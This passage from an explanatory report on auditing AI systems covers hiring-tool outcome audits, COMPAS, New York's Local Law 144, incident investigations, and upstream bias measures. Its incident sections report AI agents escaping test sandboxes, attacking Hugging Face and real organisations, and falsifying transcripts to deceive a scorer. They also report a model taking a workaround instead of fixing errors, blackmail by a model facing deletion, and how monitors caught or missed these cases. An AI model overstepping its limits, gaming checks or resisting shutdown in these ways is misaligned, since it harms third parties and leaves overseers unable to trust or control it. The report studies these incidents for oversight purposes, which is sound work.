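Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 sets the significance level, which limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

For selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, the formula gives a required sample of about 385 people per group, and for rates of 12 and 10 percent, about 3,800. The impact ratios are similar, at 0.80 and 0.83, but the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 2. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that gap. Outcome audits are therefore weakest for selective employers, even though a small difference in scores can have its largest relative effect there.

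Small groups cause a similar problem. Even if the auditor knows the larger group's 50 percent rate almost exactly, they need about 190 people from the smaller group to distinguish a 40 percent rate from it. If the smaller group makes up 2 percent of applicants, the employer needs about 9,500 applicants in total.

Matched pairs require fewer cases because the two applications in each pair have the same qualifications. Suppose that in 12 percent of pairs only the man succeeds, and in 2 percent only the woman does. The gap is again 10 percentage points, but detecting it takes only about 110 pairs, or 220 applications instead of 770.

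### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018) is the study of face-classifying software that Mökander and colleagues mention. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified between 21 and 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

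Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2 percent at Microsoft, 4 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group.

The researchers had only black-box access and never established what caused the errors. The companies, which could examine their own data and models, made the repairs. This is good evidence that a public outcome test can lead companies to improve their products even if it doesn't identify the cause of the errors. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity helped, although nobody had measured those two companies' earlier error rates. Both tests used the same photographs, so they don't show how much the new versions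 improved on other faces. They also measured the products' accuracy, not how their use affected people.

### One dataset, two verdicts on COMPAS

Auditors can have plenty of outcome data but no agreed standard, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were charged with new crimes over the following two years. The table counts a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

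| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new charge within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new charge, share with a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new charge, share with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share with no new charge (false discovery rate) | 37% | 41% |

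The false positive rates ProPublica relied on differ between the groups by a factor of almost two. The false discovery rates are much closer, which supports the reply from the developer, Northpointe. Vadlamani and colleagues mention auditing software called AVOIR that confirmed both claims. This is the same conflict as in the ranking-tool example, and it arises here because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

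*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a free toolkit for fairness audits, recommends choosing a measure according to what a decision does to people. Auditors should concentrate on false positives if the decision can hurt people and on false negatives if it offers help. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe were both counting false positives. ProPublica divided them by the number of people who did not reoffend, and Northpointe by the number with medium or high scores. Someone still has to decide whether fairness to defendants or the reliability of a score for judges matters more, and that question can't be resolved by collecting more data.

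The outcome data also record charges, not crimes, so part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent may reflect policing. Suresh and Guttag describe this measurement bias in courts' risk tools.

### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies the outcome view to automated hiring tools. An employer must publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but need not explain how the tool works or repair any particular stage. The calculations are simple enough to automate, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software for doing so.

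However, the required ratio may not measure who gets a job or even an interview. For a tool that produces scores, auditors compare the shares of each group that score above the median. In the earlier example, women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. If equal numbers of each apply, about 54 percent of the men and 46 percent of the women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.85. The employer whose strict threshold produced a ratio of 0.65 would still publish 0.85. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone, the whole decision process or part of it. An audit can therefore satisfy the law without being end-to-end.

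Equal selection rates can also hide exclusion. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, two of whom work for the auditing company Eticas, imagine an employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. The impact ratio is 1.00, but almost no women applied, perhaps because the employer has a reputation for not hiring them. They would also compare the applicants with the wider population, which an auditor can do without knowing anything about the model.

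### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Two employers can use the same tool and the law may cover only one of them, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report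 is a violation. Their sample also came mostly from companies that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. The penalty for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed its report, which included ratios below 0.8, before the students began their search. In the reports that remained, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

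Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the published audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 companies. Of the audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so a law that covered only sex would have missed them.

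The data behind the ratios were often poor. The rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers, so a company's published audit may include few or no records from its own applicants. If there isn't enough historical data, auditors may use test data instead, as they did for 16 percent of the audit reports. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which will give every group about the same result whatever the tool does.

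Information on race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, the rate lies between

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*),

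assuming that all the missing applicants belong to that group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 known applicants from one group and half of the applicants from the comparison group, which gives a ratio of 0.80. With 50 applicants unaccounted for, the rate could be anywhere from 27 to 60 percent and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.20.

In audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. The true ratios could be higher or lower than the published ones, but an employer that doesn't know which groups its applicants belong to can't offer much reassurance about how it treats them.

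### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The staff also found at least 17 potential problems in a set of 32 companies' published audits that the department had already reviewed, identifying only one.

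Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check whether employers repeat their audits every year. But it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

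The department has since appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The law firm advised clients in November 2026 to list the automated hiring tools they use. The department is also pursuing companies over prices and subscriptions, so it isn't yet clear how much effort it will put into hiring audits.

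New York's experience is a poor test of outcome audits because the law lets employers judge whether it applies to them and the city has barely enforced it. Creating a central register of audits and requiring employers to report any scoring tool they use would address much of this problem. Missing demographic data and small groups would remain a problem even under strict enforcement.

### What to do about a bad result

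An employer might publish an impact ratio of 0.68. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 does not require any action when an audit reveals a disparity. Legislators could add such a requirement, but the employer would still have to find out what to change. An employer that licenses its tool may have no access to the model or its training data. Microsoft and IBM could respond to *Gender Shades* because they had built the products themselves.

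The verdict may also depend on the chosen measure, even when nobody disputes the outcomes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then checked its predictions with several toolkits. For race, IBM's toolkit reported no bias based on the difference between groups (7.2 percentage points) but reported bias based on the ratio (1.56). These figures imply that the model predicted a high income for about 20 percent of one group and 13 percent of the other. When both rates are low, a small difference between them can produce a large ratio.

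A standard that works for one population may not suit another. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a threshold for flagging biased decisions performed poorly on people unlike those used to set it, and recommends setting a new one for each deployment. Selection rates also can't measure harms that occur where no one is being selected. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential decisions such as hiring, while stereotypes can also appear in everyday uses.

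### Monitoring a live system

Like a paired test, an outcome audit goes out of date when the system changes. Repeating it every year, as Local Law 144 requires, helps only if the data are new, because an audit of old data can't detect a fault that the vendor introduced later. Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

Vadlamani and colleagues therefore propose monitoring systems continuously. Auditors would first define a limit, such as a minimum impact ratio, then repeatedly estimate the risk that the live system is violating it. If the risk became too high, the developer would correct the system and the auditors would check the new version. Full retraining is often too slow, so the developer may need a temporary measure, such as changing a threshold. Vadlamani and colleagues don't report a trial of the whole process.

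Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests a fair system every week on new data, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods that allow for repeated checks, including one that works like a series of bets.

Suppose the auditor sends matched applications from men and women every day and considers only the pairs in which exactly one applicant succeeds. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies the total by 1.2 whenever the man succeeds and by 0.8 whenever the woman does. If the system treats men and women alike, the two results are equally likely and the expected value stays at a dollar. The chance that the total ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how often the auditor checks. If men win 60 percent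 of these pairs, the total grows by about 2 percent per pair and typically reaches $20 after roughly 150 pairs. The auditor can raise the alarm then, without waiting for the end of the year.

Monitoring is harder when it depends on later events. An employer may need a year to learn whether the people it hired do their jobs well, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Selection rates are available immediately, but they can change because different people are applying, even if the tool treats each applicant as before.

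Monitoring real decisions also means that the tool affects people while the auditor collects evidence. If a tool selects 12 percent of men and 10 percent of equally qualified women for interview, an auditor needs about 3,800 women's applications for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. By then, about 76 women will have missed an interview they would have had at the men's rate. An employer can reduce this risk by first running the tool alongside its existing process without showing recruiters the scores. That trial would show whom the tool favours, but not how recruiters would respond to its scores, one of the main things an end-to-end audit is supposed to capture.

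## The case for investigating after harm

An auditor who inspects a system before launch can list hundreds of possible faults but may have little idea which will hurt anyone. A post hoc auditor starts from an incident, so they know that at least one fault has caused harm and can concentrate on the stages that contributed to it.

Aviation has investigated accidents for decades. After an airliner crashes, investigators independent of the airline and manufacturer recover the flight recorders, reconstruct the flight and publish their findings. Under international rules, the purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, which gives people who made mistakes less reason to hide them.

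The drawback of investigating after harm is that people have already been harmed. The second of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came in March 2019, less than five months after the first, while the investigation of the first was still under way.

An incident can also reveal a test that nobody had thought to run. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, but the company has since added one.

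Disclosure by one company can put pressure on others. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which cited OpenAI's announcement and encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. Meta disclosed a similar incident around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

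But someone has to notice the harm first. A plane crash is hard to miss, but the applicants whom the ranking tool rejects all get the same email. A gap of two percentage points between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women may never produce an incident to investigate. Post hoc audits therefore suit sudden, visible failures much better than small differences spread over thousands of decisions.

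### The order of work

Suppose a hospital finds that the ranking tool scored 60 nurses who trained abroad below the threshold of 70, although the hospital would normally have interviewed most of them.

The vendor first has to preserve the résumés, the scores, and the exact version and settings of every layer as evidence. An engineer who repairs the tool straight away may destroy the only copy of the faulty version. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

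Next, the investigators establish the timeline. The low scores began on 12 May. That day, the vendor changed the system prompt and the program that extracts text from résumés. It replaced the language model a week later, so the new model can't have started the problem.

The investigators then try to reproduce the failure by running the saved résumés through the saved version, several times each because the output is partly random. If the low scores return, they can test the two remaining explanations. Restoring the old prompt should raise the scores if the new prompt caused the problem. If the extraction program is dropping foreign qualifications, typing them in by hand should raise the scores. Working out how much each of several causes contributed to a harm takes more formal methods.

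Finally, they check that the proposed remedy addresses the cause. Adding ten points to every foreign-trained nurse's score would satisfy the hospital, but if the extraction program is at fault, it will harm foreign-trained teachers in the same way.

Incidents involving AI agents are harder to reproduce. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets out a method for investigating them and says that companies must at least keep the full transcript and snapshots of the agent's files. These records may not be enough if the agent used live websites that have since changed. Investigators could have another language model imitate the websites' replies, but that only approximates the original conditions.

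### Mistake or misalignment

The right remedy can also depend on why an agent acted. In one hypothetical, a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was evading oversight, it may find a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the first case a mistake, because the model caused harm without realising it, and the second misalignment, because the model knew it was violating the user's intent.

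To tell competing explanations apart, investigators work out what each one predicts. In one experiment, researchers asked the language model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to code that already contained many errors the check would block. The instructions required the model to fix them all, but in 13 percent of runs it found a workaround instead. Its written reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

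The model used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, as it should have if it was avoiding work. It never said that another programmer in the same position need not fix the errors, which it should sometimes have said if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model trying to hide the workaround should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but this one didn't. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that the model might have recognised the last test as a test.

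The same article lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, a model facing deletion blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs. The rate fell to 18 percent after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's goals. The ten cases were chosen to make the point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour has a more innocent explanation.

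### Six days at OpenAI

The incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 began with a test of how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to an isolated environment. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

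OpenAI then invited three outside investigators. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, between July 29 and August 16 |
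| Period covered | June 26 to July 13 |
| Agreed questions | Which models took part; what instructions they had; what they did; how they reasoned; whether they concealed their actions; whether they worked together; whether the test itself contributed |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages to each other, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Access to the main model | None |
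| Out of scope | How the behaviour arose in training; whether it was part of a wider pattern; the safeguards; the extent of the security breach; OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the scope and general terms |

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can show how the attack worked, but not how many agents stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an unauthorised message board. Some of these transcripts were already in the first set.

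To check how complete this collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that agents in the collection had produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90 percent of the activity.

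The extra visits also corrected mistakes. Wijk and colleagues had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

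Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Early reports had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

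The test had also contributed to the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the specified way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI could remove those tasks, but that wouldn't change a model that responds to an impossible task by breaking into another company. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

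Agents had falsified records in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment, and whenever agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators may have missed subtler falsification. Flight recorders don't have this problem of falsified records, because an aircraft can't edit its own recording.

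The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them and pick out passages for people to check. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch any of them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. They judged that careful people with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

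### What the terms left out

This investigation covered the first half of the order of work above well, with most of the logs and a detailed timeline. But the investigators couldn't reproduce the behaviour because they had no access to the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators also had no mandate to look for causes in training or examine the planned remedies.

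An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but testing it was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine whether the test contributed, and their answer is among the most useful in the report. Still, they could look for causes in the test but hardly at all in the model.

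Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation's short duration, fixed questions and redactions as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority auditors should have. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that limited, voluntary investigations, including this one, produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

The investigators were more positive, calling the exercise an excellent precedent. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions noted in the report, which include information about how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred.

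In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that METR relies on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings. Their frankness is helpful, but readers can't tell what the report would have contained without that pressure.

### METR's plan for finding root causes

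On July 28, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its two parts. The first would establish what happened, including whether agents deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second would find out how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause.

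Investigators would be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would interview staff and use software to search the training data for earlier episodes of the same kind. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation, or retraining a model without part of its data to see what changes.

For example, to test the theory about cooperation, investigators could first count the training examples that rewarded agents for accepting instructions from other agents. They would then train one version of the model with those examples and one without, and put both in a copy of the test. If only the version trained with the examples joined in the cheating, the examples would be a likely cause. If both versions did, the investigators would have to look for another cause, and a developer who had simply deleted the examples would not have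 fixed the problem.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits this narrower kind, since six of its seven questions have close equivalents in the proposal. A narrow investigation becomes a problem if a full one never follows.

### Anthropic's second diagnosis

Anthropic changed its assessment of its own incidents in less than two months. In each incident, a model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The July report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were simulated, and Anthropic took this at face value.

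In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It had since rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, editing the available evidence to see whether their actions changed. This separated the misconfiguration they all shared from the differences in their dispositions.

Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence without the preceding transcript. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

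Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when given added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it.

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Closing the connection is therefore a remedy, but the models would still be reckless the next time a barrier fails.

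The company also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Since this version really was a simulation, the rates may not carry over to real systems.

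Anthropic found no single root cause in training. The tendency to interpret evidence conveniently appeared in training records but didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably didn't reward it directly.

This is a company's account of its own products, and the involvement of outsiders had already improved it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some from runs with internet access. Staff found them while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Under its agreement, METR will investigate for an initial eight weeks and can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees about confidential matters. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's.

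### What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI and Anthropic let investigators in voluntarily, but California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

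The definition is narrow, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. Amendments to the bill had limited some categories in this way, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The fourth category doesn't require harm, but a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

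Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions, and the last is the hardest to satisfy. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording is less clear, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive it.

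On August 10, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence about falsified transcripts 16 days later. Arnold and Llerena had already objected that a company may need an investigation to find out whether deception occurred, even though the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

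The public would have learned little even from a compulsory report. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary. In California the report goes to the state, and the bill text published by the law firm Sidley exempts it from the state's public records law.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the authorities there, but GovAI points out that the rules don't require an independent investigation. Article 73 matters more for the ranking tool. Once it applies to hiring tools, providers will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count even if nobody was physically hurt.

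The US government is still developing its approach. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a disclosure process. The guidance that federal agencies published that month is voluntary.

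*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and says California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On November 18 the California governor's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order a model's emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law.

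Companies might object that wider reporting would distract engineers during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full report once the incident is over. They also suggest an option to combine and anonymise reports so that a company isn't punished for finding its own problems. US aviation already collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, so investigators there can learn from some failures before anyone is hurt.

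## Do faults found upstream predict harm downstream?

An auditor who inspects a dataset or a pre-trained model hopes to find faults before they cause harm. This works only if the faults the auditor can measure are the ones that later hurt people. If a model with a bad upstream score is no more likely than others to treat people unfairly in use, stage audits may reject good models and approve bad ones. Researchers have tested the link between upstream faults and later harm mainly by measuring social bias in a model before and after adapting it to a task.

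### Word embeddings and fine-tuned classifiers

The first large test concerned WEAT, the association test for word embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made embeddings with two common programs, word2vec and fastText, and built them into systems for two tasks. One was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish. They made the embeddings more or less biased by changing the training text or adjusting the finished embeddings. Each time, they compared the WEAT score with the gap between groups in the system's errors.

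"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared bias in word embeddings with bias in the applications that use them. Across hundreds of models, the researchers found no correlation that held in all conditions. For coreference resolution, they found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings, probably because the embedding test, WEAT, and the task both involve common occupations. They found none with fastText. In English hate-speech detection, higher WEAT scores went with a larger gap between groups in how much hate speech the system caught when the researchers adjusted finished embeddings, but with a smaller gap when they changed the training text. They advise developers to measure bias in the application itself.

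These were old-fashioned embeddings, so Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested what they called the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes a model absorbs in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise 28 occupations from about 400,000 online biographies, and separately to detect toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

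For the biographies, the upstream measure was how strongly the model associated each occupation with "he" or "she". The downstream measure was how often the classifier recognised the occupation in "he" biographies compared with "she" biographies. Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues altered the model by adding random noise, by applying an algorithm that removes bias, or by skipping pre-training.

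Downstream bias in the biography task hardly changed. At every level of debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he". Even without pre-training, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the toxicity task, some changes modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay".

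Yet in the unaltered model, upstream and downstream bias were correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity-group terms. Steed and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to stereotypes in both the pre-training and fine-tuning data, rather than to upstream bias causing downstream bias. In their statistical model, reducing the upstream association by about as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in the downstream ratio, while a 10 percent increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a change of 6.5 percent.

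The share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data predicted the bias, but the bias stayed almost the same when Steed and colleagues balanced the data. This was presumably because the wording of the biographies still differed. They also deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned certain identity terms. The pre-trained model still rated the single word "gay" as toxic, while a model without pre-training lost the old pattern of bias. Pre-training therefore did matter when the fine-tuning data contained no mention of a group.

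Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with another model, BERT. Balancing the pronouns failed again. They then used BERT's embeddings to find words close to "he" and "she", and deleted the 75 most relevant from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited text, the pre-trained model was less biased for every occupation. This downstream repair relied on upstream associations to find the words. Because the tasks were the same as in the earlier study, the result provides little evidence about other uses.

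Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reported more promising early results from reducing bias upstream, before the final round of fine-tuning. For models that combine images and text, however, *From Global to Local* (2025) compared all 28 combinations of its upstream measures, downstream measures and protected attributes, and found no measure with a consistently strong correlation.

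### Prompting

Many companies now adapt a model by writing instructions for it, without changing its weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias carries over when a model is adapted this way. They gave four models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B) 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which worker the pronoun referred to.

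The researchers measured the difference between how often a model picked an occupation when the pronoun was male and when it was female. They calculated this first from the model's next-word predictions and then from its answers to a prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two results was at least 0.94 in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when they gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 worked examples, including examples that contradicted the stereotypes. In a separate question-answering test, correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

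A high correlation of this kind shows that the same occupations are affected in the same direction, but the size of the bias can still change. If the gaps for four occupations shrink from 40, 20, −20 and −40 points to 4, 2, −2 and −4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though 90 percent of the bias is gone. In Llama 3 8B, the upstream score was a poor guide to the size of the bias. Prompting reduced the average gap from 28 to 7 points in sentences that made clear who the pronoun referred to, but the gap rose slightly, from 46 to 49, in sentences that left it open.

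### Why the results disagree

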